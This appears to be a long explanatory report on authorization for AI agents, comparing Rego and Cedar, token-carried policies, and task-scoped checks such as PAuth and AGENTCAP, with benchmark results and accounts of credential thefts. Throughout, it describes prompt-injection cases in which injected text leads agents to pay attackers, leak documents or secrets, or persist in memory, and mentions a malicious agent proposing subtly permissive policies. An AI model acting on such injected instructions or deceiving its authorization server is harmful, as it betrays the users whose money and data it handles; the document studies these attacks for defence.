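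A request can easily lack a field that the policy needs. In the framework draft's sample request, the agent sends an item number, a quantity of 1 and a price of 42.99, but no field called `amount`, so the shop's enforcement point has to produce one. If it copies the price and ignores the quantity, an agent can add ten of the items, worth 429.90 dollars, despite a limit of 50. If it uses the price in the request, the agent can state a false one. The engine would apply the rule correctly in both cases. A sound check takes the price from the shop's catalogue and multiplies it by the quantity.

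Even then, the rule limits each call, not the total, so an agent could make ten requests of 40 dollars each. To limit the total, the enforcement point would have to include the cart's current value in the input. The two drafts also apply the limit to different actions. The Rego draft's appendix limits purchases to 50 dollars and leaves cart additions unlimited, which makes more sense for a shopper who can still empty the cart before paying.

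### Choosing between the languages

| | Rego with OPA | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Decisions about any structured data | Access decisions |
| Result | Any value, including text or a list | Allow or deny |
| Prohibitions | The author decides how they combine with permissions | A forbid always overrides a permit |
| Schema | Optional | The validator needs one |
| Is one policy stricter than another? | No general method | The symbolic compiler can decide for the rules it supports |
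| Distribution and logs | Standard interfaces | Left to the operator |

Rego can express more. A rule can search lists, combine records from several sources, and return the reason for a refusal along with the decision. A company might write a rule that uses a list of teams and a list of servers to check whether an agent's user belongs to the team that owns a server.

The same freedom makes mistakes harder to see. The Open Policy Agent documentation warns of a common one, using the example of a policy that no application may be named "bitcoin-miner". A rule that checks whether some application has a different name is true as soon as one harmless application exists, even if a miner is running beside it. The correct rule checks that every application has a different name. A rule for an agent's email tool could have the same fault if it is meant to require that all recipients are colleagues but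 passes when only one is.

Cedar gives up some of this expressiveness so that its policies can be analyzed. Liu and colleagues note that no procedure can decide, for every pair of Rego policies, whether one allows only what the other allows. Reviewers can still test Rego rules and read them carefully, which may be enough for a short rule like the cart limit. The difference matters more when several teams edit a large set of rules, because individually reasonable rules can combine badly.

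The best-known speed comparison is a 2024 paper on Cedar by Cutler and colleagues. It found Cedar much faster than Rego and OpenFGA, another authorization system. Cedar's own developers, most of them at Amazon, ran the test. Both Cedar and OPA have changed since then, so the result may not apply to current versions.

*Policy Engine Comparison for Agentic AI, OBO & Impersonation Workflows* (2026), from CNOE, a group that works on companies' internal software platforms, says Cedar is 42 to 60 times faster than Rego. It reports that Cedar takes less than a millisecond per decision and OPA takes 1 to 100 milliseconds, but it cites no test for these figures. The gap may not matter much for agents, because a language model often takes a second or more to produce its next tool call, and few users would notice another ten milliseconds. Speed matters more at a gateway that handles many thousands of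 calls a second.

Who maintains a policy engine may matter as much as its speed. CNOE reports that Apple hired OPA's maintainers in August 2025, with plans to end the commercial products built around OPA, and that this raised doubts about the project's future. OPA is open source, so other companies can continue developing it. Cedar depends heavily on Amazon, and CNOE finds fewer tools for testing Cedar policies outside Amazon's cloud.

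### Policy checks in agent products

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building and running agents. An AgentCore gateway sits between agents and their tools and enforces Cedar policies. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an example rule for a refund tool permits a refund only if the user's name is John and the amount is below 500 dollars.

The rule takes the amount from the inputs that the model chose for the tool, which AgentCore places in Cedar's context, and the name from the OAuth token, whose fields AgentCore attaches to the principal as tags. A refund of 400 dollars for John is allowed. A refund of exactly 500 dollars, or one of 400 for another user, is denied unless a different permit covers it.

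This rule identifies the user but not the agent. Any agent that presents John's token at that gateway gets the same limit, whether it is a support assistant or a tool that should only summarize tickets. The gateway could distinguish them only if the token named the agent and the rule checked that name. A policy engine therefore depends on the identity arrangements of the first two views.

Strata, the identity vendor, uses Rego for a similar purpose. Its proxy for MCP servers evaluates a policy on every tool call, with the agent's identity and the requested MCP resource among the inputs. One of Strata's published policies checks token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. The new token's scopes must all be present in the old one:

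requested scopes ⊆ scopes of the original token

An agent with files:read could not use a token exchange to obtain files:write. The policy defaults to false but then allows every other way of obtaining a token without restriction. An administrator who saw only the first line might think the policy is much stricter than it is.

Rego is hard for newcomers, so some vendors supply rule templates. Affinidi's *OPA policies reference* describes 26 for its agent products, 20 for the agents and 6 for a gateway. An administrator fills in the settings, reads the resulting Rego and sees the results for several sample requests. The templates help with common limits, but someone still has to choose limits that suit the company's work.

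### Rules that travel with the token

AWS and Strata assume that one organization controls the gateway and writes the rules. When an agent shops or books travel, it uses services that other organizations run. The user's employer may have a rule about spending, but an outside shop has no copy of it and no reason to run the employer's policy engine. Liu and colleagues propose putting the rule in the access token, so that the agent carries it to each service.

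Their Rego draft builds on Rich Authorization Requests, a finished OAuth standard that lets a client describe the access it wants in structured fields. Each service decides the format of those fields. In 2024 Cecchetti, then at Amazon, proposed filling them with Cedar policies, but that draft expired in August with its security section unwritten. The newer Rego draft gives the agent a larger role.

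1. The agent proposes a policy in its request for a token. It also lists the actions and web addresses that the policy concerns.
2. The authorization server checks that the policy is valid Rego and contains no dangerous operations, such as calls to other websites. It compares the listed actions and addresses with what this agent may request, and can ask the user for consent.
3. The server issues a token that contains the approved policy. If the policy is too long, the token carries a reference to it and can include a hash, which the service uses to confirm that it has fetched the right text.
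4. The service takes the policy from the token and evaluates it for every action.
5. If the policy does not cover an action, the service can explain what is missing, for example a maximum amount or the user's confirmation. The agent can then choose a more modest action, ask the user, or request a new token.

The draft recommends the more modest action when the agent has only slightly exceeded its limits, since constant requests for new tokens would slow a long task. Scopes can still set an outer boundary. For example, a token could have a general scope for the shop's cart and a policy that narrows it to items of $50 or less.

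Liu and colleagues let the agent propose its own limits, although they regard its model as untrusted. The authorization server is supposed to catch a policy that allows too much, but it need not run a Rego engine, and its main check covers only the separate list of actions and addresses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could submit a policy that looks strict but contains a subtle gap. They recommend a light analysis for obvious contradictions and leave final responsibility with the service. The draft also permits a safer arrangement, in which the company registers policies in advance and the agent refers to one of them.

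The user's approval is also only as good as the match between the policy and the description on the screen. In the framework draft, the user agrees to "Add items under $50 to cart", but the rule also allows an item that costs exactly $50. The gap is wider in an earlier proposal, *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026). The user sees a similar sentence about adding items to a cart, but the sample policy tests only the transaction amount, so on its own it would also allow a $40 purchase.

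The two organizations must also agree on field names. The service builds the input for the policy engine, and the draft leaves the structure of that input to an agreement between the client and the service, typically in a developer guide. A rule that checks `input.amount` has no value to check at a shop that calls the field `total`. The agent then can't buy anything if its policy permits purchases below a limit, and may have no limit if its policy instead prohibits purchases above one. The proposal is therefore more useful to companies that have already arranged to work together than in South's case of an agent that encounters an unfamiliar service during a task.

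The service also has to run rules that an outsider wrote, and a badly designed policy could tie up its engine. An earlier version of the draft, from March and also by Liu and colleagues, stated that Rego guarantees termination. The June version instead warns that some evaluations may never finish, and it requires services to limit the time and resources a policy can use. It also recommends a maximum of 4 kilobytes for a policy inside a token, because many proxies reject requests whose headers exceed 8 kilobytes.

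Liu and colleagues, of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, published version 00 of the draft in June 2026 as an individual submission, which the IETF has not endorsed. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless they post a new version. The framework draft followed in July and is also at version 00. Companies can use OPA or Cedar at their own gateways without waiting for either draft.

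## The view that permission should belong to the task

The fourth view is that the user's request should determine what the agent may do, and that the permission should end when the task does. A policy engine can cap an agent's bank transfers at 500 dollars, but the cap is the same whatever the user has asked for. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a user who tells an agent to pay 100 dollars has not agreed to a payment of 499.

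Permission for an agent depends on who is calling, can last for months, and determines whether the assistant may make transfers at all. If permission belongs to the task instead, it depends on what the user wanted, and the check is whether the request calls for this transfer, of this amount, to this recipient.

The case for tying permission to the task is strongest when identification works perfectly. Suppose an agent has its own certificate, the user's consent and a token with the right scope. The user asks it to pay Bob, but an injected instruction leads it to pay a stranger. Better identification would not prevent this, because the bank has already identified the agent and the user correctly, and the amount is under the cap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls authentication necessary but insufficient.

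The problem also arises without an attacker. In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, McGuinness (2026) observes that even when every token is valid and every request is in scope, nothing may check whether the agent is still pursuing the task the user approved. A token can also remain valid after the approval it was based on has ended.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) estimated how much access an agent holds beyond what its current task needs. The test used office tasks at a fictional company, with 15 permissions weighted by risk. Limits for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted access that an agent with every permission would have. Adding a classifier that read each task raised this to 84.4%, though that figure includes permissions the classifier removed by mistake.

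### Five gaps in agent identity

Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that identity systems built for people cannot be extended to agents. They list four differences. An agent consists of weights, prompts and credentials that others can change, rather than a body. Its working context often resets, whereas a person persists across time. Fingerprints and faces give people a stable means of verification, but an agent may behave differently on identical inputs. An agent also has no legal standing except what it derives from a person or organization.

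They then identify five gaps that they consider structural, meaning that engineering alone will not close them. Some of these gaps follow from the four differences much more closely than others.

No credential shows whether an agent's reasoning is sound or whether an attacker has hijacked it. Agents' lack of stable behaviour makes this worse, but human identity systems don't verify intent either, and a bank employee with a genuine badge can still steal. Agents differ from people in how easily an outsider can redirect them, since a paragraph in an email may be enough.

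In recursive delegation, where one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third, no deployed protocol proves which person authorized the last action. Legal standing explains why the chain has to end at a person, but not why this proof is missing. Much of the remedy that Otsuka and colleagues propose is a protocol and a shared log format, which engineers could build.

The identity integrity gap arises because an attacker can take over an agent while its credentials remain valid, and an operator can run hundreds of copies under one identity. Of the gaps, this one follows most directly from the differences between agents and people, because nobody can copy a person. Giving each copy its own key would reduce the problem but would not reveal a takeover.

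**Governance opacity.** Otsuka and colleagues cite Gravitee's survey, in which organizations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. They also warn that strict rules push employees toward unapproved agents. None of the four differences implies this effect, and employees have long used unapproved software for the same reason.

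Checking every interaction could become expensive, since *n* agents can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for a thousand agents. Fewer pairs would need checking in practice, because few agents would talk to every other. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established baseline costs.

The five gaps are real problems, but only identity integrity clearly supports the claim that agents need a new foundation. The argument also compares agents mainly with people, although companies already have identity systems for software. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate workload identity as ready for production and say OAuth handles a single step of delegation well.

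Kasselman and colleagues reach the opposite judgment in the AIMS draft. Some of the existing standards they reuse already come close to tying permission to a task. For instance, a transaction token applies to one transaction and stops working if someone changes the amount. Services use these tokens internally, after accepting an agent's request.

However, the AIMS draft says that translating a task into the permissions it needs is out of scope. It leaves this to a planning step before the agent requests access. The two groups disagree about whether to reuse existing identity standards, but neither has solved this translation problem, which is central to the task view.

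McGuinness tries to fill the gap within OAuth. The agent submits a structured description of the task, with its goal, resources and constraints. The authorization server works out the necessary permissions, and a person approves them. Every later token refers to that approval, and the server stops issuing tokens once the approval expires or is revoked.

This July 2026 proposal, an individual draft, supports the case for extending OAuth, but it doesn't check whether each action serves the task. McGuinness considers it sufficient for low-risk work and recommends a further check on each action where mistakes would be serious.

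### PAuth: from a sentence to one payment

Sharma and colleagues designed such a check, called Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth). They distinguish an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob", which also includes the values. An OAuth scope usually covers only the operator. Finer scopes would not be enough, because some values don't exist when the user gives permission.

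In the main example, a user writes, in effect, "if my Citi credit card balance is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account". Nobody knows the payment amount until Citi reports the balance.

1. The user reviews and signs the task text, so the agent cannot alter it. Citi and Chase both receive the text.
2. Each server's own language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the result breaks the restrictions three times, the server authorizes no calls for the task.
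3. Ordinary code then extracts the parts of the program that determine calls to that server and drops the rest. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice. Chase's slice looks roughly like this:

```text
let bal = Citi.getBalance(my_citi_account)
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer(my_chase_account, my_citi_account, bal / 4)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed "envelope", which also records which call produced the number.
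5. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300. The amount and recipient match, so the payment goes through.

If a hijacked agent requests 301 dollars or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The user also gets a question when the task contains a value the server cannot work out, such as the address in an instruction to email "the third address" in a file on the user's computer.

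Under the simple shopping-cart rule, an agent could report a false price. The envelope solves this problem. In one of PAuth's test tasks, the bank pays a shop only if the amount equals the cart total the shop signed. But the user must trust each server to report its own data truthfully, and every server involved sees the task text. The services also have to adopt the system. If Citi did not sign its balance, Chase would have nothing to verify and would have to ask the user.

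PAuth's published matching procedure accepts a call if any rule matches, and it does not appear to count how often the agent has used a rule. It might therefore accept a second identical payment of 300 dollars. Sharma and colleagues say that servers must separate sessions themselves to stop an agent from replaying a call from another session, but preventing a repeat within one task requires a limit on how often a rule can be used.

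### What AuthBench tested

Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench to measure whether PAuth allows what a task requires and nothing else. They started with AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks for studying prompt injection, and added five tasks that involve both a shop and a bank. AuthBench has 100 tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which change an important value such as the recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition.

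Many AgentDojo tasks leave out details, so AuthBench includes original and refined versions. One original task is to "check and update" next month's rent payment. The refined version specifies that the payment should be 1,200 dollars.

| Version | Tasks completed without an extra question | Adversarial calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Refined | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

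The outcomes were the same in AgentDojo's own software and in OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own machines. GPT-4.1 did the translation in all the main runs, and three other models made no errors on the subsets they were given. Translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model and the type of task. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls, so asking about every call would have interrupted users often.

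The perfect score against adversarial calls is not very surprising, because once a server has the right slice, ordinary code compares the values, and a call with a different recipient cannot match. None of the adversarial calls simply repeated a correct payment, so the score does not cover that case. The translation that produces the slice is harder. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

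PAuth never refuses a call without asking the user, so a "stopped" call is one that PAuth asked the user about. If the user approves the 301-dollar payment, it goes through. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often people would approve such a payment.

### AGENTCAP: brief permission and untrusted data

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts the check between the agent and its tools, so the services behind the tools do not have to run language models. For each tool call, the agent must obtain a capability, a signed token that permits one kind of action on one resource for a stated purpose. In the paper's example banking policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds, works once, and requires the agent to already hold permission to read the balance.

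The language model chooses the purpose from a list with entries such as "pay bill" and "send payment". A hijacked model can choose a permitted purpose and still try to pay an attacker, so AGENTCAP also tracks where important values came from.

The policy's author marks the user's instruction and certain data fields as trusted, and free text from sources such as emails as untrusted. In the banking policy, the recipient of a payment must appear in trusted data. If an injected transaction record contains an attacker's account number and no trusted source does, AGENTCAP refuses the payment. If the user's instruction contains the number, the payment can proceed even when the number also appears in an email.

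This works well when the user names the recipient, but less well when the user asks the agent to pay an emailed bill, because the correct account number may appear only in the email. AGENTCAP would block the payment if the policy distrusted that field, but a policy that trusted it would also let a forged bill through. The example policy protects only the recipient, so it would miss a changed amount, which PAuth would detect.

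Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on all of AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases, and on InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark, with 1,054 attacked cases. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AGENTCAP | User's task completed under attack, without and with | Change in completion with no attack |
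|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0.00% | 72.96%, 69.92% | −2.0 points |

The reduction in successful attacks is large. The effect on ordinary work is harder to judge, because a loss of 7.2 points is only seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and the losses on InjecAgent are two tasks and one task out of 51. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

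The remaining attacks on GPT-4o fell outside what the policy covered. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others changed a value the policy did not protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Suresh and Gao leave testing against attackers who adapt to AGENTCAP for future work.

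The checks themselves were fast, with a median time of less than 0.2 milliseconds for every operation measured. This weakens Otsuka and colleagues' concern about overhead, at least for ordinary signatures and rules. The more elaborate cryptographic proofs they discuss would take longer.

### Tasks are vague

People rarely give instructions as exact as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, because an OAuth scope gives an agent too much power even when the instruction is clear. The AuthBench results support this, since PAuth stopped the adversarial calls that changed only a value, all of which would have passed a check on the scope alone.

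The reply doesn't make vague instructions less common. In 29 of the original tasks, PAuth had to ask the user because the wording left something out or referred to information elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues expect agents to resolve such details before submitting the task, and they think current models can easily do this. AuthBench did not test that expectation, because it supplied the refined wording.

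Refinement also shifts responsibility to the user. If the task is to email "the third address" in a file, the agent can read the file, insert the address into the task and highlight it for the user to confirm. But the agent is untrusted in PAuth, and if hijacked, it might insert an attacker's address. If the user signs the text without noticing, every server will enforce a task that contains that address.

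Some vague requests go undetected. In one AuthBench task, the user asks for a refund of "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice finds the first listed incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and permits a refund to its sender. If two people had each sent that amount, the slice would select one of them without checking which one the user meant.

### Plans change

Chen (2026) notes in *Authorization use cases* that the permissions an agent needs may become clear only as it plans and carries out a task. For example, an agent booking a trip may find the hotel full and need a different one at a different price.

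PAuth proposes reducing the number of approvals by having the agent plan for longer before acting, so that it submits one comprehensive task, with its conditions, instead of many small ones. This works for the credit card payment, where the user can state the condition in advance, but less well for the trip, because nobody can list every hotel problem beforehand. When an unforeseen problem arises, the user has to answer a question or approve a new task. McGuinness likewise requires a new approval before an agent's authority can grow.

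Dick Hardt's *AAuth-Mission* (2026), an exploratory draft that extends the AAuth proposal, gives the agent more freedom. The user approves an objective and constraints, and the agent works within them without asking at each step. The draft borrows this idea from a military doctrine in which commanders set the aim and let their subordinates choose the method. The agent can change hotels on its own, but an attacker who controls it can also act freely within the same constraints.

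The best evidence on this trade-off is the AGENTCAP study's comparison with Progent, an earlier system that had GPT-4o generate rules for each task as it ran. Both systems let through a similar share of attacks on AgentDojo, but without an attack, the agent completed 68.04% of tasks with Progent and 78.35% with AGENTCAP. Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's rules often allowed only the values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. This supports the objection that rules derived from a task can be too rigid.

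AGENTCAP avoids some of that rigidity by checking where a value came from, without predicting the value. When it refuses a call, it returns the reason so the agent can try another way.

But refusals carry a penalty. With the default settings, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7. The example policy requires 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and stop payments. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them to recover:

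1 − 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.801

An agent that adjusts its plan by trial and error could lock itself out of a legitimate payment.

### Someone must translate the request

People did most of the translation for AGENTCAP. Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each AgentDojo domain from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze it before the tests. They had therefore seen the kinds of request the policy had to allow, which a company's administrator usually cannot see in advance. The results are good evidence that checking the source of a value works, but weaker evidence that anyone can turn an unfamiliar request into suitable limits.

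PAuth uses a language model for the translation, which raises the worry that one model is writing the rules for another. Sharma and colleagues reply that the server's model cannot read web pages or emails, so an attacker cannot reach it through them. They add that a mistranslation will usually cause an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule would do harm only if it happened to match an attacker's call.

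That argument is persuasive for attacks but less so for misunderstandings. The agent and the server may run similar models and misread the same phrase in the same way. The agent would then make the wrong payment, and the server's rule would allow it.

Noyan tested two classifiers on a simpler form of translation, in which a classifier reads a task and selects from the 15 permissions. Both made frequent errors on 100 test tasks at the settings used for the main comparison.

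| Classifier | Tasks with a needed permission missing | Tasks with an unneeded permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for this job | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples | 11% | 42% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using a classifier in a company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, should be at least 0.90. No tested setting of either classifier met both conditions. Noyan also warns that a classifier will grant too much if an attacker alters the task description.

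Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, and current models would probably do better. But GPT-4.1 made no mistakes in AuthBench when it had exact instructions and a full description of the tools. The experiments therefore support the reply that models can translate clear tasks, but not the assumption that ordinary requests will be clear enough.

For common kinds of work, McGuinness suggests that an industry could keep a registry of standard task types, each with a template for the permissions it needs. People could review the refund template once, and the model would then only have to recognise a refund request and fill in the details, rather than work out the permissions from scratch.

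## Do accumulated permissions make agents priority targets?

If nobody removes an agent's permissions when a task ends, they accumulate, and an agent that handles many tasks can end up with access to much of a company. Some security specialists expect this to attract attackers. A ZDNET article warns that agents on corporate networks could become "every threat actor's fantasy", because an intruder who controlled one could move from system to system. Runloop, a technology company whose founder is quoted in the article, republished it on its site.

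The warning combines a claim about damage with a claim about attackers' choices. The claim about damage is that an agent connected to *n* systems offers an attacker all of its permissions through one point of entry:

*P* = *P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ

Accumulated permissions make agents priority targets almost by definition, and a combination of permissions can be more dangerous than the same permissions held separately. For example, an agent that can both read confidential mail and write to outsiders can leak the mail, which neither permission alone would allow.

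Whether attackers go after agents first is harder to establish. Roughly, an attacker's expected gain from a target is

expected gain = *p* × *V* − *c*

where *V* is the value of what the target opens up, *p* is the chance of success and *c* is the cost of trying. Accumulated permissions raise *V* but do not determine *p* or *c*. A backup program or an administrator's account may offer the same access for less effort, so an agent can be very damaging to lose without being what attackers look for.

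### Three ways to an agent's permissions

An attacker can steal an agent's credential, steer the agent by prompt injection, or break into the platform that stores credentials for many agents. These routes give different amounts of access and require different defenses.

| Route | What the attacker gains | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a credential | Whatever that credential allows, without needing the agent | Expiry or revocation |
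| Steering the agent | Whatever the agent can do through its tools, subject to any checks on them | Stopping the agent and removing the hostile text |
| Breaking into the platform | The stored credentials of many agents or customers | Securing the platform and revoking every credential it held |

An attacker who steers an agent could also obtain credentials that work without it. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (June 2026) described a weakness in a version of Anthropic's Claude Code that runs in automated software pipelines on GitHub. When the agent processed untrusted text from GitHub, it could expose the pipeline's secrets. Security researchers found the weakness, and Microsoft was not reporting a theft.

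### How permissions build up

Agents accumulate permissions partly through repeated requests for access, because MCP's step-up procedure adds new scopes without dropping old ones. A refresh token can keep a grant valid for months, so an assistant that needed to change files for one afternoon in March may still be able to change them in June.

Shared keys have a similar effect, because a shared key has to carry every permission that any of its agents needs.

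Access can also outlast the work it was granted for. Pellera (2026) describes a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. In February 2026, malware infected a device belonging to a vendor's employee. By April, attackers had had access to Vercel's internal systems for two months through an unrevoked OAuth token belonging to an outside AI productivity tool with access to Vercel's Google Workspace. Resetting passwords and requiring a second login factor made no difference, because the attackers used the tool's grant and never had to log in as an employee.

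The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers these problems under ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* lists several patterns of this abuse. For example, a manager agent with broad access may pass all of it to a worker agent that has one narrow job. An agent may also store credentials or session data that are misused in a later session.

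PointGuard AI, which sells security products for AI, traces the entry to a mismatch between agents and identity systems designed for people. It says that least privilege is impossible for an agent without its own identity. This is slightly overstated, because two agents with the same job could share one narrow account without either having excess permissions. But least privilege becomes impossible once agents that share an account need different permissions.

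OWASP lists the misuse of tools separately, as ASI02. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice agent that someone tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. The agent may need access to both the documents and email, so removing excess permissions might not prevent this. The OWASP entries identify kinds of risk but do not measure how often attackers exploit them.

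It is also unclear how much unnecessary access agents have in practice. Noyan's experiment suggests that an agent with every permission has far more than a typical task requires, but the company in it was fictional. An operator could get a better figure by comparing the permissions each agent holds with those it used over several months:

excess share = 1 − (permissions used ÷ permissions held)

An agent that used 6 of its 15 permissions would have an excess share of 60%. Some of the unused permissions might be justified, since an agent that restores backups may need its most powerful permission only once a year.

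### The confused deputy

Prompt injection lets an attacker use an agent's permissions without stealing its credentials. Norm Hardy described an older form of this problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A company sold time on a shared computer that had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was allowed to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics there. The directory also contained the company's billing file.

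Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing data was lost.

The company authorized the compiler to write to the system directory, and the user authorized it to write to the user's own files. When the compiler opened a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, and so cannot get the compiler to write to that file just by naming it.

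An agent can become a confused deputy. Suppose a support agent can read every customer's records because it serves every customer. One customer submits a ticket that asks for another customer's address. The agent requests the address from the database, which returns it because the agent has permission to read that record.

The compiler at least kept the file name separate from its instructions, whereas a language model receives its instructions and the customer's ticket as one text. PointGuard AI also describes confused deputies among agents, where an agent with few permissions passes valid-looking instructions to an agent with many.

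Block's rule of limiting software to what its current user may do would solve the support example if the agent ran with the customer's permissions. The rule would not help an employee who may read every record and whose agent opens a hostile email, because the attacker would benefit from the employee's permissions as well as the agent's. AGENTCAP comes closer to Hardy's remedy because it checks whether an important value came from a trusted source.

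The effects of steering can also outlast a session. According to Microsoft, an attacker who can place text where an agent will read it can often get that text into the agent's memory, usually by email. Ending the session without changing the memory may not remove the attacker's influence.

### The Drift thefts

The best-documented large theft began at Salesloft, a sales software company whose Drift product is a chatbot for company websites. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records about their customers, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens for all those businesses.

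According to Salesloft, quoted in CyberScoop, the attacker broke into the Drift platform's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens there. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google's threat researchers, report that the attacker used the tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Google estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected (The Hacker News, 2025).

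The attacker then searched the stolen records for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker's main purpose was to collect credentials. They later found that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, was one of the victims and published a detailed account. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days working out what it contained. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

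Salesloft cancelled the connections on 20 August. Its notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, six days after losing the data.

In the published accounts of the Drift theft, the attacker used Drift's tokens directly and did not have to manipulate the chatbot, so an integration with no language model could have exposed its customers in the same way. The theft still often appears in arguments about agents because Drift is an AI product. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* uses it to introduce the OWASP entry, and the Cloud Security Alliance argues that autonomous agents will magnify the same problems of trust and visibility.

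Later thefts support this reading. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes how attackers stole Salesforce tokens in October 2025 from Gainsight, which makes customer relationship software. Okta says the tokens of more than 200 organizations were at risk. In June 2026 an attacker got into the market research platform Klue and, according to Microsoft (2026), used its credentials to find and copy data in customers' Salesforce systems. Drift, Gainsight and Klue all stored credentials that gave access to many customers' systems.

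### Attackers with agents of their own

In autumn 2026, two campaigns combined AI agents with stolen application credentials, but the agents belonged to the attackers.

The first attack hit customers of ConnectWise, which supplies software to firms that manage other companies' IT. According to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), an attacker obtained the credential for ConnectWise's Microsoft 365 backup app. By the evening of 16 October, the security company Huntress had confirmed unauthorized sign-ins to 162 tenants, the separate areas that Microsoft's cloud keeps for each customer. A backup app needs read access to mail and files to copy them, and write access to restore them. Anyone with its credential gets the same access in every tenant that has approved the app.

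Palmer's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (2026) reported that ConnectWise shut down its backup service and two other cloud services while it investigated an attack. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which had used an AI agent framework called ARTEX to speed up its work. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) cautions that Microsoft's findings were narrower than headlines about an AI agent hacking 2,250 tenants. That figure counts the tenants the group targeted, and not all of them necessarily lost data.

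Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes the other campaign. Attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that OAuth applications use to prove their identity. The attackers' agents then acted as those applications inside the organizations that used them.

Jones (2026) adds in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that the sign-ins began on 28 October and the credentials were still valid. In one case, the attackers took credentials and data from cloud vaults and storage accounts and also misused the victim's AI services.

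These campaigns could make every exposed credential more dangerous, including those of agents. Automation lowers *c*, the cost of trying, so an attacker can test thousands of secrets without first choosing the most promising ones. If so, being a priority target matters less, because attackers will eventually try nearly every exposed credential.

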